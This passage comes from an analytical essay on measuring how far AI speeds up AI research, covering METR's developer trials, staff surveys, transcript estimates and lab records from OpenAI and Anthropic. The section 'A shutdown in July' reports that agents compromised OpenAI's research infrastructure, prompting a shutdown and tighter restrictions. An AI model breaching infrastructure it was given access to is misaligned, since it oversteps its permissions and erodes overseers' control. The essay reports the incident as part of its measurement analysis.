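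A forecaster can't tell from a good score how much more work a laboratory will get done. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are usually scored automatically, while most real work depends on knowledge of a project and its history. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. So a task that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. METR's horizons are mostly based on comparisons with people like the contractors, although a laboratory would be using AI to replace the maintainers' time.

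Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions. Performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which is some reason to trust the trend. But even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems have far shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. Using the companies' internal data, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The corresponding horizons on METR's chart would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, but Naam extrapolated these from the models' scores on other benchmarks. If METR's horizon stayed 41 times as long, the horizon on real work would be about 19 months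 behind it at the latest doubling time. Naam also finds that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, which would make the delay increase over time.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because an agent that can't solve a tidy problem with a clear score will probably do no better on a messier version in a laboratory. METR used tests this way in September 2026 to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It had ten business days and five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Such tests become less able to rule out a large acceleration as models start to pass nearly all of them.

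Because of Amdahl's law, the tasks AI still fails at could limit the labour uplift in a forecast. If choosing and judging ideas took up 20% of researchers' time and AI took over everything else, labour uplift could not exceed a factor of 5. Tests can help show which tasks AI still can't do, but calculating the limit also requires data on how researchers spend their time.

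## Measuring how much time AI saves researchers

The time AI saves on a task is how much longer the same person would have taken without it. Nobody can observe both times, because a person solves a problem faster the second time. Experimenters therefore compare similar tasks done with and without AI, and survey respondents guess how long their work would have taken without it. Even with perfect figures for every task, an analyst would still have to decide which tasks to count, because having AI changes what work people do.

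### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Before AI, the researcher spends 20 hours writing four programs and 20 hours planning experiments and interpreting results. AI then cuts the time per program from five hours to one but doesn't change how long the other work takes.

The old week's work now takes 24 hours, a saving of 16. *Uplift on old tasks* is 40 divided by 24, or 1.67.

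But the researcher keeps working after those 24 hours, for the full 40-hour week. Suppose programming still takes half of the week, which is now enough time to write 20 programs. Without AI, those programs would take 100 hours and the whole week's work would take 120. *Uplift on new tasks* is 120 divided by 40, or 3. The apparent saving is 80 hours, twice the length of the week itself.

The 16 extra programs are probably worth less than the original four, because the researcher didn't think they were worth five hours each. *Uplift in value* is the increase in the value of everything the researcher produces. If that value is the square root of the number of programs times the hours of other work, going from 4 programs to 20 multiplies it by the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

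METR (2026) distinguished these three measures in a May note and used the same formula for value as an illustration. With other formulas, uplift in value would still be between 1.67 and 3, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It is at least 1.67 because the researcher could do 1.67 times as much of the old mix of work. It is at most 3 because a researcher without AI could have done a third of the new week's work in 40 hours but preferred the old mix, so the old week must have been worth at least a third of the new one. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this. Economists use the same reasoning to work out how much price changes matter to shoppers who change what they buy.

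A forecast needs uplift in value, because it has to estimate how much more research gets done. The labour uplift of 1.25 in the hypothetical laboratory at the start came from comparing how long the same week's work took with and without AI. This is uplift on old tasks, so it would understate the gain if researchers used the saved hours productively.

The gap between how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. Uplift on new tasks is then 3.9, even if the website is of no use to anyone.

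All of this assumes that people know how much AI helps with each kind of task and divide their time accordingly. If they are wrong, uplift in value can fall outside the range.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to test how AI affected developers' working time. METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

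The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, the developer wrote a description and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Each task was set before the flip, so AI couldn't appear to save time just because the developer had chosen a task it was good at. When allowed to use AI, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor.

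Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers believed their uplift from AI was 1.25, but METR measured 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. They predicted moderately well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6, but they were wrong about whether AI helped.

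Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers already knew them very well, so AI could help less. Becker and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for new projects or for code that a developer doesn't know. Inexperience with the Cursor editor is a less likely explanation, because AI slowed down the 44% of developers who had used it before by a similar amount.

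The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because coding agents have improved so much since then. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured still matters, because most later figures come from people's own estimates. The trial also suggests that counts of code can mislead. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI, so they would have looked more productive by that measure even though they took longer.

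### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
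| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals are consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

The design requires developers to do half of their tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

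If developers hold back even a few such tasks, they can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, an uplift of 2.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured uplift will be 1, meaning no time saved.

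METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to go without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The refusals and missing tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But that minority matters most to a forecast, because researchers at AI companies probably resemble the most enthusiastic AI users more than the developers who were content to work without AI.

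METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter trials and pay more. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop people from holding any back but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each person to work entirely with AI or without it. That would also avoid the problem of held-back tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample.

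A laboratory could largely avoid these problems by comparing older models with newer ones, instead of AI with no AI, because nobody would have to give up AI.

### Asking people about speed and value

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and participants don't have to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers. METR asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long.

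METR also asked respondents three questions about value: how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median uplifts were between 1.4 and 2.

These answers fit fairly well with the earlier example, where an uplift of 3 on new tasks corresponded to an uplift of 2.24 in value. METR had expected a larger gap between the two, because it assumed that many people were using AI for things of little importance.

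METR used one of the value questions to ask about other years as well:

| Date | Median uplift in value |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 |

These figures may well be too high. Developers in METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, had expected about the same uplift as survey respondents reported for that month, 1.3, but AI was in fact slowing them down. If people still overestimate by a factor of 1.5, the 2026 figure drops from 2 to about 1.3. But respondents now have better tools and more practice with AI, so nobody knows whether this correction still applies. As far as METR knows, its first trial is the only study to have compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people.

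If people overestimate by the same factor each year, the factor cancels out when comparing years, so the growth between years is more reliable than the estimate for any one year. But all three figures come from a single survey, so the 2025 figure depends on people's memory of how useful AI was a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show how accurate their forecasts were.

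To check for bias, METR removed ten respondents whose answers were inconsistent or impossible, which hardly changed most of the results. It also examined seven people who reported a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. It found public work to check for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

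Another check asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. This suggests they find AI very useful, but METR considers it weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and the benefit of a worker's extra output goes mostly to the employer. A future survey could make this hypothetical choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

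The sample may not be typical either. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey about it.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers themselves. A manager can compare a team's output with that of similar teams in the past, whereas a researcher mostly notices how quickly the code appeared.

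### Estimating time from agent transcripts

A coding agent's transcript records everything the user asked for and everything the agent did. METR (2026) tested whether such transcripts could replace a trial, using 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026.

METR calculated the time spent with AI from the users' messages. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

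The ratio between the two times ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. METR calls each ratio a soft upper bound on that person's uplift and believes the true figures are substantially lower.

The first problem is the accuracy of the AI judge. METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and they were usually within a factor of two or three, but mostly too high. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it can't detect when a later session undid the work. Its estimates are also based on how long a general engineer would take, although the staff know their own projects and would be faster. When METR asked several of the seven staff to estimate their own speed-up for a few days, every answer was below the central estimate from the transcripts. People probably overestimate their own speed-up, so this suggests that the transcript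 estimates are too high.

Transcripts also contain only the work for which people chose to use AI. If someone spends four hours coding four times as fast and another four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an uplift of 2.5 instead of 4. Some of the coding may also not have been worth much. METR checked eight pieces of one person's finished work and found that the person wouldn't have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. These made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

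The method captures work done in parallel, which METR's trials could not fully count because they timed one task at a time. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. However, it is unclear how valuable the extra parallel work was.

Epoch AI has also used AI judges to estimate how long the work of engineers on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. It too calls the estimate an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

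A laboratory could apply the method to every researcher each month at little cost. It would have to keep the same judge or also run each new judge on old transcripts, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in productivity.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Public figures for uplift inside a leading laboratory come mainly from Anthropic, which has surveyed its staff about several models.

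| Model | Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | About 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 130 | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Internal models | Autumn 2026 | Not public | About 12 (informal) |

The table combines different groups of people and different kinds of average, so the rapid growth it appears to show may be misleading. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed heavy users, and a few very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. METR also guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. If so, their answers are closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value.

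Anthropic used the survey for Claude Opus 4.6 as its main evidence in a February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought it could.

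METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the survey could not support this argument. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw no chance would have given the same answer. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and a heading above the question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign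 of strong pressure but had only summaries of the conversations. It notes that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

One of the five never directly answered the question even then. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, but it dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating research after months of public use.

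When Anthropic assessed its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it relied less on a survey. It gave most weight to its experience of using the model every day, which had convinced it that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. According to a summary of the assessment, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic again asked staff whether the model could replace entry-level colleagues, and one of 18 thought it could, up from none in the previous survey. With so few respondents, that change means very little.

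Anthropic said it took the separate uplift figure of 4 seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, but it did not think overall progress had even doubled, partly because research also needs compute. It also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. This is some direct evidence that people inside a laboratory also overestimate new models, at least in the first weeks.

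Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4x" meant. It could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee think, talk and type four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

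The difference is large. In the earlier example, if AI makes programming seven times as fast, uplift is 4 on new tasks, 2.6 in value and 1.75 on old tasks. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, in the sense of everyone working faster at everything. Kwa (2026) estimated about 2.5 from the growth in Anthropic's code output, though colleagues at METR disagree. If the true figure were 4, Redwood's median forecast for the automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Anthropic later published more about the survey with Claude Opus 4.7.

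The latest figure is much higher and even harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff informally put the uplift from internal models at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, infers an uplift of about 10 from the pace of progress reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She calls her estimate very uncertain but finds the two figures surprisingly close.

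The match is impressive only if the staff meant the same thing as Cotra. Cotra's 10 means that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes. If the staff instead meant that their current tasks would take 12 times as long by hand, the formula from the example gives an uplift in value of about 4.8, which is still very large but only half of what Cotra infers. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the wording of the question, the number of people who answered and the spread of their answers.

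### Which way each method errs

| Method | What it can estimate | What it leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial by task | Time saved on tasks chosen in advance | Extra tasks; much of the work done in parallel | Too low once people hold back tasks or refuse to take part |
| Survey about speed | Perceived time saved on current tasks | Whether the tasks were worth doing | Too high |
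| Survey about value | Perceived gain in the value of all work | Any outside check | Probably too high |
| Transcripts | Time needed to reproduce AI-assisted work by hand | Work done without AI; value | Too high |
| Informal staff reports | Unclear without the question | Who answered, and how many | Probably too high |

Trials now tend to underestimate uplift and the other methods tend to overestimate it, so their results might serve as lower and upper bounds. For developers outside the laboratories around the start of 2026, this would put uplift between about 1 and 3. The lower bound is rough because METR's intervals were wide and the trial covered earlier months than the survey.

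This range is too wide for most forecasts, but a laboratory could narrow it by using several methods on the same people. It could run a short, well-paid trial, survey the participants about speed and value, and analyse their transcripts from the same weeks. Comparing the results would show how far off the survey and transcript estimates were, and the laboratory could then correct later estimates without repeating the trial each time. METR has proposed checking its transcript method against a trial in this way. The correction would go out of date as models and working habits changed, so the laboratory would need a new trial every so often, each harder to run than the last. Anthropic has not published a trial of its own researchers, so the informal figure of 12 has no measured lower limit.

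## Code, experiments and agent work: records from inside the laboratories

Trials and surveys take up researchers' time, but a laboratory's computers already record which agents are running, who changed which code and which experiments used which chips. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI sorts these measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include researchers' time, agents' running time and spending on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Process measures describe how the work is done, such as which tasks researchers give to agents and how often a person has to step in. Outputs include changes to code and the number of experiments.

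Code and experiments are outputs only in a limited sense, because in the growth equation they are part of research effort, R, and the output is the gain in software efficiency. A laboratory could double both without finding improvements any faster.

### Agent hours and spending

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people had worked.

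An agent running for eight hours can accomplish much more or much less than a person does in a workday. An agent that spends all day on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total, and three agents that spend all day trying to fix the same bug add three. But an agent may finish in one hour what would take a person a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific output, and OpenAI itself expects research to speed up by less than the increase in its measures of activity.

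If an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, the August figure would mean that agents had multiplied OpenAI's research labour by 4.1. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which would raise the multiple to 6.7. OpenAI's own survey suggests a much lower value. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, the uplift in value is about 1.7.

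A few heavy users account for much of the activity. Fortune (2026) reported that most people used agents "more sparingly and hesitantly" than the few who ran many at once. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that top users were spending up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

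Median spending therefore quadrupled in about two months, while running time rose only 1.8-fold. The typical researcher may have been catching up with the heaviest users, or agents may have used more tokens per hour or a more expensive model. Extending the spending trend would give a very different forecast from extending the running-time trend.

The dollar figures also depend on OpenAI's price list. If the company halved its prices, recorded spending would halve even if researchers worked as before. A forecaster who wants to calculate growth in research effort from spending shares, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, needs to know what the AI costs the company to run. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million on staff and research compute, and its researchers use AI worth $90 million at list prices. AI appears to make up half of research spending, but if it costs $30 million to run, its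 share is a quarter.

### What agents finish on their own

Success rates are closer to what a forecast needs because they don't count failed work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, The Rundown AI reports.

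OpenAI can't ask researchers to grade every task, so an AI agent classifies them. In September, OpenAI said it groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counts only those whose real outcome the classifier can find. It excludes uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't tell whether 30 of them succeeded, and agents succeeded at 32 of the other 70. The reported success rate would be 46%. The true rate could be as low as 32% if all the undecided tasks failed or as high as 62% if they all succeeded. Agents might well do worse on the undecided tasks, because it is easier to confirm that a program runs than that an analysis is right.

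The estimates of human time may also be wrong. When METR had an AI judge estimate how long its staff's work would have taken by hand, most of the estimates were too high. If OpenAI's classifier also overestimates, some of its two-to-four-hour tasks would take a person an hour or less. The trend would still be sound if the error stayed the same size from month to month.

More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. For these tasks, a success rate that includes assisted work would be more than twice the unaided rate, so it matters which one a company reports. The number of interventions also doesn't show how much help the agent needed. A researcher who spends two minutes correcting an agent still saves most of a day, much more than one who spends three hours on it. OpenAI could record how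 long the interventions take as well as how many there are.

The biggest problem with the trend is that researchers changed what they delegated. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices of task could explain part of the improvement. Suppose researchers delegate only checks on training runs and complex coding tasks for inference, and agents' success rates stay at the 79% and 25% that OpenAI reported for them. If checks rise from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI did see a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs between January and August. The bias can also go the other way, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems.

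To correct for this, OpenAI could calculate the October success rate for each kind of task and then average the rates, weighted by the March mix of tasks. However, tasks of the same kind can also get easier or harder. A better check would be to give each new model a saved sample of the March tasks, including the code and data as they stood at the time. Researchers would have to keep the solutions out of the training data.

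Anthropic also publishes success rates. They look much higher than OpenAI's, but the two companies use different tasks, judges and rules, so the figures can't show whose agents are better. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty, from trivial to open-ended, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem might take a person 20 minutes.

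In OpenAI's interviews, researchers complained about agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop," meaning careless AI output. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This could be an early sign of AI contributing ideas as well as labour, though the examples were selected. If OpenAI recorded whether a person or AI first proposed each improvement to a model, it could report the share that came from AI for every release.

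### Eight times as much code

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to the essay that reports these figures instead compares the present with 2021–2025, which includes a year when output was already rising.

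Anthropic puts Claude's share of this code at more than 80%, counting only lines that it merged into production and could trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar percentage for OpenAI in April 2026. He was counting code that models wrote or co-wrote, and "co-wrote" could cover anything from a whole program to a single corrected line.

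If, as Anthropic reports, each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who spend their days directing Claude are unlikely to write 60% more code by hand. Anthropic says the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically, and that its tracing has gaps, so Claude's true share is probably higher.

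A large rise in code doesn't necessarily mean a large rise in useful work. Anthropic notes that GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion a year, but few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive. Anthropic says its eightfold figure also measures quantity rather than quality, although the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

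Some of the extra code is work nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic hadn't thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. They also improved a product rather than the next model, so they contributed little to the feedback loop.

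Code quality has probably not fallen enough to cancel out the increase. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude now reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A laboratory could measure quality more directly by recording how much of its new code is still in use after three months, how often people have to repair it, and how long they spend reviewing it.

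### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also used its records of real work to test research judgement. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had taken a detour. It then showed various models the work up to each detour and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

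Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the cases. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% score doesn't show that the model has better judgement than a researcher. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were poor and the rest were strong, a model with these two win rates would make the better choice about 24% of the time.

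The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. A plausible suggestion might have failed for reasons that only running the experiment would reveal. Anthropic could test this by restarting some sessions from the point of the detour and letting the model carry out its own plan.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than choosing a project. Newer models still scored near chance on TASTE, in which they compare whole research proposals. A forecaster might therefore expect AI to take over the day-to-day direction of experiments well before it sets a laboratory's priorities.

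### A common list of research tasks

Total tokens or lines of code don't show which parts of research AI is doing. Epoch AI has tried to fix this by listing more than sixty research tasks. The US government's occupational database, O\*NET, describes computer scientists' work too broadly to help. One task it lists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software," which covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

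Epoch AI's list is much more detailed. Its "run" category, for example, has separate sections for monitoring training runs, keeping clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. Where AI seemed likely to automate two parts of a task at very different times, Epoch AI split the task in two. It also divided work that depends on research taste into smaller parts, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it.

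OpenAI used the list to sort the tokens its coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of the activity was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring. The rise in technical help is consistent with other records, which show that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the company's main internal support channels. Several teams had also seen attendance fall at the sessions they held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

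The number of tokens is a poor measure of a task's importance. An agent may write thousands of lines to build a dataset, whereas a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. Planning would probably make up a small fraction of tokens even if AI did much of it. OpenAI's finding that agents produce very little high-level planning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI plays a small role in planning, although its researchers' complaints about agents' judgement support the same conclusion.

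In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied Epoch AI's scale of automation to the company's own work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of work, and a separate Claude graded how much of it AI was doing.

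By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time, so tasks that take up more of the week count for more. This makes it more useful than a count of tokens for estimating labour uplift. If Claude cut human time by 90% on the 26% of work it led and saved no time elsewhere, uplift on old tasks would be about 1.3. Anthropic would also have to keep the weights fixed, because if it updated them as people spent less time on automated tasks, those tasks would count for less and the index could stop rising while automation continued.

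OpenAI and Anthropic both used Epoch AI's work, but their results can't be combined because OpenAI broke down tokens by task and Anthropic broke down working time. If each company published both breakdowns, outsiders could compare the two companies task by task and see which tasks still take up most of researchers' time and so limit further gains.

Any such list of tasks will need updating, because new tasks will appear and AI systems may not need some of the current ones, such as writing summaries for each other. Epoch AI warns that if AI makes progress in ways that don't resemble human research, a list of what people do now could miss it completely.

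### A shutdown in July

OpenAI's compute records from the summer of 2026 show how quickly a laboratory's work can change. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

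On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra fell by another 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had about three times Astra's allocation before the drop, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

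Total compute therefore barely changed in a week when work on Astra fell by more than half, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. A forecaster who saw only the totals would have missed this large interruption to work on the newest models.

The same episode is a reason to distrust short snapshots. Anthropic's September figures on how it divides its compute cover one week, 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家. If Anthropic's allocation can change as fast as OpenAI's, comparing an unusual week with the next snapshot could easily suggest a false trend.

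### When more experiments mean more progress

Experiments are closer to research progress than code is, because laboratories use them to decide which improvements to keep. OpenAI has counted experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and the number reached a new high in August 2026. The company found that the number rose along with Codex use, but cautioned that its compute had also grown a lot.

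The number of experiments per researcher equals the compute used per researcher divided by the compute used per experiment. If each researcher has 10,000 chip-hours a month and an experiment takes 500, a researcher can run 20 experiments a month. Doubling the supply of chips raises this to 40 without any help from AI. Halving the size of each experiment also raises it to 40, but the smaller experiments may be less informative. If chip supply and experiment size stay the same, agents can raise the number only by using idle chips.

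Growth in compute alone could have greatly increased the number of experiments per employee at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after ChatGPT's release, the company's compute grew 3.7-fold per year and its staff 2.3-fold per year. If those rates continued, compute per employee roughly doubled between January 2025 and August 2026. The number of experiments per employee would have roughly doubled too, if experiments stayed the same size and took the same share of compute.

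An average per "active experimenter" can also mislead, because the number of people counted can change. Suppose 100 people run ten experiments each, and agents then allow 50 colleagues who had never run any to run two each. The laboratory now runs 10% more experiments, but the average per active experimenter falls from 10 to 7.3. OpenAI's record is more impressive if many such newcomers joined, and less impressive if occasional experimenters dropped out of the count.

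To turn a count of experiments into a measure of productivity, a laboratory would have to record much more about each one.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours used | Separates the effect of agents from that of more compute or smaller experiments |
| Purpose | Separates new ideas from safety tests, repeat runs and debugging |
| Who proposed, wrote and ran it | Shows which steps AI contributed to |
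| Human hours and cost of AI | Allows comparison of results with the effort behind them |
| Whether the result was valid | Removes runs that bugs ruined |
| The decision that followed | Shows whether anyone used the result |
| Gain in efficiency, and at what scale | Connects the experiment to software progress |

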